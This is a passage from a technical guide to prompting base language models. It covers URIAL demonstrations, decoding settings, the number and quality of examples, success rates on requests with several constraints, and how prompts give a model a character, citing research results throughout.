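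If the model still writes another question, the prompt can include the first words of the answer, such as "Guide: A long time ago, some people". *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) takes this further in experiments where models read a dialogue and predict a decision. Each prompt ends partway through a line of structured data, just after the field name "decision" and an opening quotation mark, so the decision is the natural next token. This works best when the answer is short. In longer answers, the opening words supplied in the prompt also determine part of the answer's form.

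### Restyled demonstrations

URIAL, the prompt that Lin and colleagues built from their comparison of base and chat models, has about a seventh as many words as Askell and colleagues' prompt. Its rules and three demonstrations total 671 words, or 1,011 tokens. The rules describe the text's layout and specify that answers should be helpful, honest, well structured and safe. Headings mark each query and answer. The queries are how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.

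The name stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", and restyling is the method's main idea. A plain demonstration might answer the energy question with a short list such as "Solar energy, wind energy". The restyled answer opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list of topics with some details on each, and closes with a short summary and an offer of further help. Lin and colleagues chose this form because people tend to prefer answers written like ChatGPT's. The answer about torture is a refusal that includes sympathy and a suggestion to go to the authorities.

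They compared several prompts on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 graded the answers to ordinary requests and ChatGPT graded the answers to harmful ones, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. "Retrieved demonstrations" are the examples most similar to each request, taken from a collection of 800,000.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six qualities | Words per answer |
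|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162.4 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87.1 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 156.5 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200.0 |

URIAL's three fixed, carefully written demonstrations scored higher on average than three relevant ones retrieved for each request, but the comparison changes several things at once. URIAL also adds rules and a new style, and one of its demonstrations shows how to decline a harmful request. More than half of its lead in the average comes from safety, and its lead in helpfulness is only 0.24.

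The graders may also have overrated the style. Llama-2-70B with URIAL was asked to suggest an original twist for a murder mystery and listed ten. Five were worded identically except for whether the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave this list 5 out of 5 for every quality, including depth.

The choice of demonstrations made little difference as long as their style was similar. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the original three demonstrations and 4.64 with a different three. Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with one demonstration and 4.74 with three. With eight, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five scores fell slightly. Someone who wants terse answers, or prose without lists, should keep URIAL's structure and rewrite its demonstrations, because the model will probably copy their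 greeting and numbered list.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

In Lin and colleagues' token comparison, the base model received each request under a query heading, followed by an answer heading. The high agreement (77.7% for the base model's first choice, 92.2% for its top three) was therefore measured with a prompt that was already useful.

Many of the disagreements are harmless. In an answer about who created Superman, after the words "two American comic book", the base model gave "writers" a probability of 58% and "artists" 13%, while the chat model gave "artists" a slightly higher probability than "writers". Either word leads to an acceptable sentence. A disagreement over the first word of a reply can have much larger consequences, because each token becomes part of the text the model continues.

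In the moon-landing example, the invented shares for the bare request were 0.6 for a list of exercises, 0.3 for a question with its answer and 0.1 for a story. Suppose the model first samples "Explain", which is 50 times as likely in a list of exercises as in the other two. The weights become 30, 0.3 and 0.1, so the list's share rises to 99%. Suppose instead that it samples "People", which is 50 times as likely in a question with its answer as in the other two. The weights become 0.6, 15 and 0.1, so the share for a question with its answer rises to 96%. After one word, the model is almost certain to continue with more exercises in the first case and with an answer in the second, although its knowledge of the moon is the same in both.

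Lin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Soon after the fifth token of an answer, the chat model's next token ranked on average among the base model's five most likely tokens, and near the end the base model often assigned it a probability close to 1.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* when they compared one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without URIAL. They gave the model 25 ready-made answers token by token and measured how much the prompt changed its predictions. The prompt's effect was large for the first few tokens and then fell to almost nothing. URIAL seems to matter mostly for starting the right sort of answer, after which the words already in the answer guide the rest. Because the answers came from a dataset, the test cannot show whether the model would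 have continued as well from its own text.

### Decoding parameters

Zhao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, maths, coding, extracting information, STEM subjects, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average. The first-turn score covers only answers to the initial questions, so it measures how well a model handles single requests. Demonstrations of single requests did not help in the same way with the follow-ups.

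With URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.2 had a first-turn score of 7.00. Without demonstrations but with the same decoding parameters, it scored 6.61. The difference of 0.39 is equivalent to 31 of the 80 answers each gaining one point. Some of it could be noise, since GPT-4 does not always give the same answer the same grade. Elsewhere in the paper, the scores for these two conditions are 6.99 and 6.52.

The parameters were a temperature of 0, a top-p of 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. Temperature had the largest effect on the base model. It changes the probability p of each possible next token in proportion to

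p^(1/T),

after which the program rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token gets all the probability. By convention, a setting of exactly 0 means always choosing that token.

At a temperature of 1, even a small chance of a bad token adds up. If each token in a 200-token answer had a 1% chance of sending the text in a wrong direction, the chance of at least one such token would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With URIAL in the prompt, all the settings gave similar scores except a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 1, which leaves even very unlikely tokens available. The instruct version of the model did about equally well with every setting.

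The repetition penalty is meant to offset the looping that a low temperature encourages. The usual method divides a token's raw score by the penalty if the token has already appeared and its score is positive. A penalty of 1.15 lowers a raw score of 10 to about 8.7, which makes the token's odds against an unpenalized rival nearly four times worse and is enough to break many loops. Lin and colleagues report a penalty of 1.1, whereas Zhao and colleagues found 1.15 in the published code, so either value is a reasonable start.

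At a temperature of 0, ten runs of the same prompt give essentially the same text, so they don't show how often the prompt works. It is better to test the prompt once on each of several dozen requests. Varied output, as in fiction or simulated conversation, requires a higher temperature, and the demonstrations then matter more.

A second test used by Zhao and colleagues suggests that demonstrations matter even when the decoding is right, although the gap between 6.61 and 7.00 is small. In this test, AlpacaEval 2.0, a grading model compares answers to 805 single requests with GPT-4-Turbo's answers, correcting for length. With the same decoding parameters throughout, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons with no demonstrations, 8.2% with URIAL and 12.5% with three demonstrations from SkillMix, a collection that GPT-4-Turbo helped to write. Good decoding may therefore be enough for a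 passable answer, while demonstrations make a grader more likely to prefer the answer to a strong model's.

### How many demonstrations?

More examples help only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues drew random examples from SkillMix and tried up to 50 with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 with Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples and then levelled off, with no clear benefit beyond 30. Llama-3.1-8B's scores fell slightly after 100.

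The quality of the examples mattered more than the size of the collection they came from. Three random SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL's three on Mistral and better on Llama. Three from Evol-Instruct, a larger and less carefully made collection, did worse than URIAL's on both models.

Testing examples before choosing them can save space in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as high as any number of random examples had. Adding a fifth and sixth example chosen the same way raised the score to 7.81. On Mistral, the fourth example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, and the next two did not help.

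The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the examples using the same 80 questions that produced the final scores, though with a different grading model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the chosen fourth example helped Llama but lowered Mistral's win rate from 8.2% to 7.5%. Examples chosen for one model also gave mixed results on others. A sensible approach is to try a few candidate examples on the intended model, then test the best one on requests not used to choose it.

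### Rules or examples?

Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the written rules, to find out which part of URIAL produced its effect. First-turn scores rose as they added demonstrations, but adding or removing the rules made little difference.

URIAL's rules require helpful, well-organized and detailed answers, and its demonstrations already are such answers, so removing the rules takes away little information. The result doesn't show that a base model would ignore a rule the demonstrations don't cover, such as a request to answer in French. MT-Bench also doesn't measure safety, which several of the rules are about. A more direct test would pair a rule with demonstrations that break it, such as a request for one-sentence answers followed by long ones.

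A second experiment altered the demonstrations themselves. Zhao and colleagues used URIAL's three examples, first alone and then with the three they had selected from SkillMix. They removed the questions or the answers, or matched questions with the wrong answers. In the "shifted" version, they moved every answer one place along, so the prompt contained all the right answers but each followed the wrong question. In the versions with random answers, these came from either the same category as the question, such as coding, or a different one. The table shows first-turn scores.

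| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Shifted answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
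| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With six demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 when the answers were correct and 2.13 when they were shifted to other questions, on a scale that starts at 1. The low score may reflect successful imitation, since every question in the shifted prompt is followed by an answer to a different one. A model that treated the demonstrations as evidence of a general instruction to be helpful should have done better, because the questions and answers were all still there. Mistral scored 5.59 with shifted answers, so the exact figure matters less than the general pattern. In 11 of the 12 results with mismatched answers, the model did worse than with no demonstrations, and in the other it did about the same.

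Example questions without answers look like a worksheet, and both models did worse with them than with no examples. Answers without questions helped. With three examples, they brought more than 80% of the improvement that complete pairs did, which suggests that much of URIAL's benefit comes from showing what an answer looks like. With six, they brought only about half the improvement that complete pairs did. This may be because matching questions to answers matters more as examples are added, or because Zhao and colleagues had selected the extra three for how well they worked as complete pairs.

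These results differ from a well-known finding on simpler tasks by Min and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that random labels in the demonstrations did little harm when a model had to classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions. In such tasks, even a wrong label is one of the possible answers and has the right format. An open request needs an answer that fits the question, but mismatched examples teach the model that answers don't have to fit.

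But copying doesn't explain all the evidence. None of the 14 example conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. They seem to have picked up a character from the examples and extended it to new situations. Descriptions can have a similar effect. Pythia 12B refused far more harmful requests once the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant.

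All this suggests that a written rule works on a base model the same way an example does, as evidence about the kind of text that follows. A rule will help if, in the training data, the text after such rules usually complied with them. It will add little if the examples already show the same thing, and if they show something else, the model may follow them instead. So when a condition matters, every example should meet it, whether or not the rules mention it.

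Imitation also causes a problem that good examples can't remove. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was honest about its own abilities, but a model that imitates a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight because that fits the character, even though the program can't.

### Newer base models

Published repeats of these experiments on base models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but researchers still use the method. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses three demonstrations to prompt the base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, on the grounds that base models tend to be unstable when they have to answer directly. Each prompt has two versions, one with lists and emphasis in the demonstrations and one with the same content in plain text, because base models may also copy the formatting. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*,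 which gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base only a short instruction, acknowledges that demonstrations would have made the comparison with the instruct model cleaner.

How far the older scores carry over depends largely on training data. *BLEUBERI* (2025) judges that Llama-3.1-8B had probably seen little or no instruction data in pre-training, unlike the Qwen2.5 models, and first trained it on 50,000 examples so that it could handle chat-style prompts. If so, Zhao and colleagues' results for Llama come from a model that had to learn what to do from its prompt. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), however, warns that Llama and Mistral base models may have trained on other models' output, which could partly explain why they scored above 6 with no demonstrations.

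Demonstrations may add little for a model that was trained on many requests with answers, and they can worsen its answers, as they did on maths problems for the Qwen base models described earlier. The same can happen with instruct models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 7.92 on first turns with no added prompt and 7.58 with URIAL. It therefore makes sense to try the bare question first with a recent base model, then add labels, and then two or three demonstrations, keeping each addition only if it improves the answers.

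## Requests with several steps or constraints

A prompt that reliably gets an answer to a simple question may fail when the request also specifies a length, a format, an order of steps and something to leave out. Each condition adds a chance of failure, and missing one can spoil the result for someone who needs them all. Most of the measurements come from instruct models, and a base model will probably do worse, so the measured success rates are better read as a rough upper limit for base models.

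### Why the chances fall so quickly

Suppose a request has five conditions and the model meets each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If it meets each condition 90% of the time, the figure is 59%. In general, the chance of complete success is the product of the separate chances:

P(all met) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

| Chance of meeting each condition | Three conditions | Five conditions | Ten conditions |
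|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To meet all five conditions 90% of the time, a model has to meet each one about 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of a correct final answer as (1 − ε)ᴺ when any error ruins the result, where N is the number of steps and ε is the chance of an error at each step. With a 5% chance of error at each step, a twenty-step task succeeds 36% of the time.

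Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how the performance of 15 instruct models declined as prompts added conditions. Each prompt asked for a short text on a topic and set one to twelve conditions, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. A program checked every condition. With eight conditions, the models met 41% of the individual conditions but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, dropped below a 50% success rate at seven conditions, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Many of the conditions were deliberately awkward, so the models should do better on ordinary requests.

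Each condition also became harder to meet as more were added. On average, the models met a single condition 72% of the time, and each additional condition lowered that rate by about 8% in relative terms. Multiplying the success rates from testing each condition alone is therefore likely to overestimate how often a model meets all of them together.

### When conditions fail together

Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva found, partly because the 41% is an average over very different models. If one model meets each condition 70% of the time and another 10%, their average is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is 0.07%. But the first model meets all eight conditions 5.8% of the time, so the two models' average success rate is about 2.9%. The multiplication only makes sense for one model and one sort of request.

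Vasileva found that a single model's failures on different conditions were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of conditions (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This small correlation came mostly from conditions that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every condition that depends on the sentence count.

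Some conditions do conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the rest, about 12% failed clearly more often than the failure rates of the separate instructions would predict. However, the paper gives a 95% range of 4.6% to 11.6% for that share, which lies just below the estimate. In one answer, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write valid JSON but missed four of the other seven instructions. Two of the four called for a markdown heading and a separate summary line, which don't belong in JSON. In other pairs, one instruction helped models follow the other. For instance, models named their sources more reliably when another instruction called for a section where the sources could go.

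A more important exception for base models is misreading the whole request. A model that continues the request as if it were a worksheet misses every condition at once. Suppose a model answers the request 80% of the time and meets all five conditions whenever it does. Its success rate is then 80% for each condition and also 80% for all five together. With the same individual rates, the rate of complete success could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

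If the rate of meeting every condition at once is well above the product of the rates for each condition, the conditions tend to fail together, and the prompt probably needs a better frame or better demonstrations. If the two are close, the conditions fail independently, and the one met least often needs attention first. A rate well below the product suggests that some conditions conflict.

### A dropped condition

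When asked to name three flightless birds in alphabetical order and say where each one lives, a model may write "Emu, kiwi, ostrich" and stop. The answer looks complete, so the missing locations are easy to overlook.

Forgetting earlier instructions is probably not the main cause of these failures. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that models could reproduce earlier instructions well and still fail to apply them together. In Vasileva's tests, the kind of condition mattered more than its position in the prompt, which made almost no difference. With each added condition, the success rate for conditions on structure fell about twice as much, relative to its initial level, as the rate for conditions on particular words. Many of the structural conditions require the model to keep track of the whole text.

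One plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it directly, is that the model continues the pattern its answer has already started. Once it has written "Emu" and a comma, it has begun a bare list of names, and the most likely continuation is another name. Lin and colleagues found that the token choices of base and chat models differed more often at the start of an answer than later, which fits this explanation.

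### Steps out of order

Suppose a user writes, "Add up the costs of the trip, then say whether it fits a budget of £500." The model answers, "Yes, it fits the budget. The train costs £180, the hotel £290 and food £90." The costs come to £560, so the verdict is wrong. The model gave it before any of the figures were in the text, and then had to continue a text that already contained "Yes".

The likely cause, though this is conjecture, is that many documents put the conclusion first, including news stories, abstracts and business reports. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions* (2024) found that open models as large as Llama-3-70B struggled with several tasks in one request, and that training on sequences of instructions improved their results. This suggests that such sequences were too rare in the models' earlier training, but the extra training itself might also explain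 the improvement.

### A negation ignored

A model told to describe a beach without mentioning the sea may begin, "Waves roll in from a calm blue sea." Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) did the best-known early study of this problem, *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*. They took 300 items from each of nine datasets and wrote two versions of each prompt, such as "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" and the same request for "an inappropriate ending". They tested GPT-3 and Meta's OPT base models in a range of sizes.

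Larger models did better on the ordinary prompts and worse on the reversed ones, while the average of the two scores stayed at about 50% at every size. Jang and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but arithmetic explains much of it. A model that ignores the changed word picks the same option both times, so its two scores always average 50%. If it is right on 60% of the ordinary prompts, it scores 40% on the reversed ones, and if it is right on 90%, it scores 10%. The larger models may therefore have ignored the instruction no more than the small ones did, and scored worse on the reversed prompts only because they were better at the original task.

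InstructGPT did slightly better than the base models, but its average was also about 50%. Worked examples clearly helped only the largest GPT-3, and only on question answering. Three 13-year-olds who did some of the same tasks beat the best method by 31.3 percentage points on average. Jang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training text favours the ordinary wording so strongly that a large model treats the negation almost like a grammatical error. Their reversed prompts used words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural" but never "not", so the study is better evidence about reversed tasks than about instructions that forbid something.

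According to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models often fail to follow negative instructions, even though the instruction partly suppresses the unwanted output. This may be because a ban has to name what it forbids, and the name makes related words more likely. Instruct models do often follow simple bans. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct avoided commas in 99.2% of its answers and the word "the" in 92.5%, but it avoided colons in only 65.8% because it often wrote headings such as "Step 1:".

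With a base model, describing the wanted text is probably safer than naming the unwanted content. For example, the prompt "Describe the sand, the dunes and the grass behind the beach" makes the model less likely to write about the sea, without mentioning it.

### A familiar task in place of the one asked for

A pre-trained model asked to give a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" may still reply "Paris". The question appears with that answer so often in the training data that putting an unusual instruction before it has little effect.

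Newer instruct models handle requests with several steps or constraints much better as they get larger. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tests Qwen3.5 models by telling them to choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment or give twice the answer to a sum. It counts failures only on items that the model got right under the normal instruction, so that not knowing the answer isn't mistaken for ignoring the instruction. On middle-school reading questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the correct answer on 95.7% of these items, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so on 4.2%.

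The trend is the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found, but these are instruct models, so the change could come from post-training, better pre-training or both. The trend also has exceptions, such as one set of arithmetic problems on which the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina read the answer from the model's probabilities for the first token, so the model had no chance to work out the correct answer before choosing a different one.

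A model can also do the right task when the prompt describes the wrong one. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested more than 30 templates on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates contained the right question, and others contained a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news. One irrelevant template put a remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences.

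With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well with the misleading and irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. It did worse only when no text connected the two sentences. With no examples, it was barely better than chance whatever the template. This suggests that the examples showed GPT-3 what the task was and the wording of the instruction added little. The other models in the study were mostly fine-tuned on the examples, so they are less relevant to prompting, but some of them did worse with the most misleading templates.

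The results from 2021 and 2022 show why a correct answer is weak evidence that a model followed the instruction. A better test is to reverse the instruction and see whether the answer changes.

### An early example that outweighs a later rule

If a prompt contains three demonstrations with long answers and then says "Answer in one word", the model may write another paragraph. Bayes's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose long and one-word answers start out equally likely, the instruction multiplies the odds of a one-word answer by 20, and each demonstration multiplies the odds of a long answer by five. The three demonstrations together multiply the odds of a long answer by 125, so the final odds are 125 to 20 in favor of a long answer, a probability of about 86%. These numbers are invented and the explanation is partly conjecture, but it fits the finding that the three demonstrations in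 the URIAL prompt affected scores much more than its written rules did.

Follow-up questions pose a related problem, because URIAL's demonstrations each contain a single question and answer and don't show how to handle a request such as "Now make it half as long." Zhao and colleagues scored the follow-up questions in MT-Bench separately, as the second turn. The table shows the scores, out of 10.

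| Model and prompt | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base, URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 (instruct) | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no demonstrations | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL extended to two turns | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL and three two-turn examples, introduced separately | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.27 | 7.73 |

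GPT-4-Base scored almost three points lower on the second turn than on the first, while the instruct version of GPT-4 scored slightly higher. Zhao and colleagues think the lack of two-turn demonstrations caused the drop. Their view is supported by the fact that adding more single-turn examples lowered second-turn scores, eventually below the score with no examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B also lost about a point on the second turn when it had no demonstrations.

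Two-turn demonstrations raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71. The best version had one line introducing the single-turn examples and another introducing the two-turn ones. Without those lines, the same examples raised it only to 6.43. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained less, from 5.55 to at most 6.31. Six two-turn examples were no better than three for either model.

### Constraints and base models

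Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also compared how constraints affect base and instruct models. They gave three pairs of models 40 questions, with and without one of eight constraints, such as using no commas or writing without bullet points. GPT-4o rated the two answers side by side, from 1 to 10, on how thoroughly each covered the topic.

| Model | Base, free | Base, constrained | Change | Instruct, free | Instruct, constrained | Change |
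|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | −8% | 8.89 | 6.59 | −26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | +7% | 8.97 | 4.66 | −48% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | −11% | 8.28 | 6.84 | −17% |

Constraints harmed the base models' answers much less. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction tuning makes a model depend on a few standard forms of answer, and that banning a common word or punctuation mark disrupts these forms. But the result doesn't show that base models are better at meeting constraints. Their unconstrained answers were weaker, so they had less room to get worse. A base model's answers also wouldn't get worse if it ignored the constraint, and the paper gives compliance rates only for instruct models.

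Some results fit the idea that instructions affect a base model by serving as clues about the document. Only two conditions also described the desired text, and both raised Llama's and Qwen's scores. One of them, the ban on bullet points, asked for "flowing prose paragraphs" and raised Llama's score by 12% and Qwen's by 16%. But Mistral's scores fell under both conditions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

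Models can fail even when a request has only one small constraint. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruct models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the option's label. Only the labels changed between versions, from letters to ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, average accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Replies had to match the right label exactly, so a model that chose the right option but wrote "2" instead of "B" scored nothing. On a harder version of the test, 98.8% of replies used an allowed label when the labels were numbers, but only 51.2% did when they were letters. Giving the models three worked examples brought no significant improvement.

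Lim and Lim trace this bias to the base models, but their evidence is weak. They compared five instruct models with their base versions in two settings. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but reduced the gap between label types in only five, so it doesn't reliably remove the bias. These results are consistent with the bias starting in pre-training, but they don't show where in pre-training it comes from or rule out that tuning sometimes adds to it. Numbered options are a sensible first choice for both base and instruct models.

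Little is known about how often current base models meet several conditions at once. The usual test is IFEval, in which a program checks conditions such as length limits and required keywords. Developers rarely publish IFEval results for base models because they generally evaluate these models with tests that don't depend on following instructions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) states that base models have to be evaluated with such tests. *No Second Run* (2026) compares seven base models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on 13 tests of common sense, reasoning, code, maths and science, but has no category for following instructions. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) is an exception because it reports average IFEval scores for both its own base models and their fine-tuned versions.

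High scores on maths or code are therefore weak evidence that a base model will respect a word limit. Anyone who needs to know has to test for it, preferably with demonstrations in the prompt so that the test doesn't mostly measure whether the model answers at all.

### Splitting the task

When a request has separable parts, running them one at a time and putting each result into the next prompt usually works better. For the trip, the first run would end after the list of costs. The second prompt would contain the list and ask for the total, and the third would contain the total and ask whether it fits the budget, so the model couldn't answer that question before it had the total.

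Splitting a request into steps helps most if something checks each step. Suppose five steps each succeed 80% of the time and a reliable check catches every failure. Allowing up to three attempts per step raises each step's chance of success to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) and the chance of completing all five to 96%. With three attempts at the whole request, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 70%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which requires a temperature above 0 and a model that doesn't keep making the same mistake.

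Taking the best of five attempts, or asking the model to correct its answer, let Vasileva's models handle only one or two more conditions. Asking the model to plan before writing made no difference.

The simplest split is often between content and form. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had instruct models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without the word "the". Llama kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when the condition was in the first prompt. Mistral kept 91% compared with 52%, and Qwen kept 59% compared with 13%. These figures come from ten questions and measure length, which is only a rough guide to content. A base model would need a demonstration of the rewriting step, such as a short passage followed by its plain version.

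Adding conditions gradually can help too. In *SWE-IF* (2025), coding models met more instructions when these were spread over several turns of editing than when they were given all at once, but the code was no more likely to work. An edit can also break a condition that an earlier draft met. Shortening a text, for example, may remove a required source, so all the conditions need checking again at the end.

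### Demonstrating the whole sequence

If the request has to stay in one prompt, each demonstration should include every step, in order, and meet every condition. Labels make this easier. For the request about birds, a demonstration about big cats could have the lines "Animal: Jaguar" and "Home: Central and South America", followed by lines with the same labels for the lion and the tiger. After "Animal: Emu", the next line will then most likely begin with "Home:", so the model is less likely to omit the country. The program can also insert "Home:" itself and have the model complete the line.

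Conversations need demonstrations with a follow-up, as the two-turn results show.

A clearer list of conditions may also help, especially with weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite sets of 8 to 20 instructions as a numbered checklist, grouped by type, with a note on which instruction took priority if two conflicted. The share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear change for Sonnet. They did not test base models. For a base model, the list would probably work best if the demonstrations used the same list format and showed an answer that met every item.

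### Checking each condition separately

A single grade for the whole answer doesn't show which condition failed. It is more useful to collect a few dozen outputs and record, in separate columns, whether each output attempts an answer and whether it meets each condition. If one condition is met 50% of the time and the others 90%, raising the weak one to 90% multiplies the rate of complete success by 1.8, while raising one of the others to 95% multiplies it by less than 1.06.

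A program can check word counts, required terms and formats. Anand and Chattaraj changed 8.0% of their pilot verdicts after an audit, so the program needs checking too. For conditions that need judgement, a person or a second model should answer one narrow question at a time, such as "Does the text say where each bird lives?"

Meeting a condition can also make the rest of the answer worse, which a list of passes and failures won't show. Llama's constrained answers showed an average quality loss of 3.5% when GPT-4o-mini graded them on their own, and a 23.4% loss in comprehensiveness when it compared them side by side with the unconstrained answers. So it helps to run the request once without its conditions and compare the two answers.

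## Giving the model a character and keeping it

To keep a character, a model has to make every line of its output fit that character. A base model has no default character to return to, so it infers one from the prompt and keeps revising that inference as it writes. It can lose the intended character because the prompt also fits others, or because something later in the text makes another more likely.

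### Clues to a character

A famous name gives a model a lot of information about a character. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs some representation of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. An invented name provides less information, though it may still suggest an age, a country or a century. The setting further narrows how the character is likely to talk, because the same person talks differently in court and on a podcast.

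A language model can identify a writer by style, without being given a name. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an Understanding AI newsletter article about chatbots' characters, describes a single small test of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model named the journalist Timothy B. Lee as the author of a 143-word excerpt from a piece he wrote after the model's release. But it imitated him poorly when it tried to continue the piece, perhaps because the training data contained too little of his writing.

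The other speaker's style also affects the model's character. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had pre-trained models write life stories in reply to "Tell me about yourself." They kept the request simple because complex or academic wording led to more highly educated narrators. One story states directly that its narrator is over 60, comes from the backwoods and grew up poor. It also describes how the narrator's mother spent the child's whole allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem, while the child wanted bread and milk but didn't dare protest. A good continuation would have to sound like someone who tells a story that way, even though the story never describes the narrator as loyal or wry.

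### Why a short description isn't enough

Suppose a prompt says only that Colin is 58 and keeps bees in Norfolk. He could be married or single, devout or not, funny or dour. Ten unanswered yes-or-no questions like these leave 1,024 (2¹⁰) different Colins who fit the prompt. Each has some weight in the sum over speakers described earlier, so separate runs can produce different men. Moon and colleagues allow for this by asking each persona the same demographic question several times and recording the spread of answers.

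The shares are not equal, which helps to explain why thin descriptions produce stereotypes. Suppose that on each of the ten questions, 70% of the beekeepers in the training text give the typical answer, and that the answers are independent. Then only about 3% of the beekeepers (0.7¹⁰) give the typical answer to all ten. A model that always chooses the likelier answer will produce one of these rare people every time, so the character is a caricature even though each detail is plausible.

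### Description, dialogue or story

A description is the shortest way to set a character, but it reveals little about how the person talks. A sample dialogue shows the voice and the layout of the turns, as the 14 conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt did for an assistant. However, a few exchanges cover only a few subjects, and a base model may copy their lines. A long story provides facts, a voice and examples of how the character behaves under pressure, but it takes up much more of the prompt.

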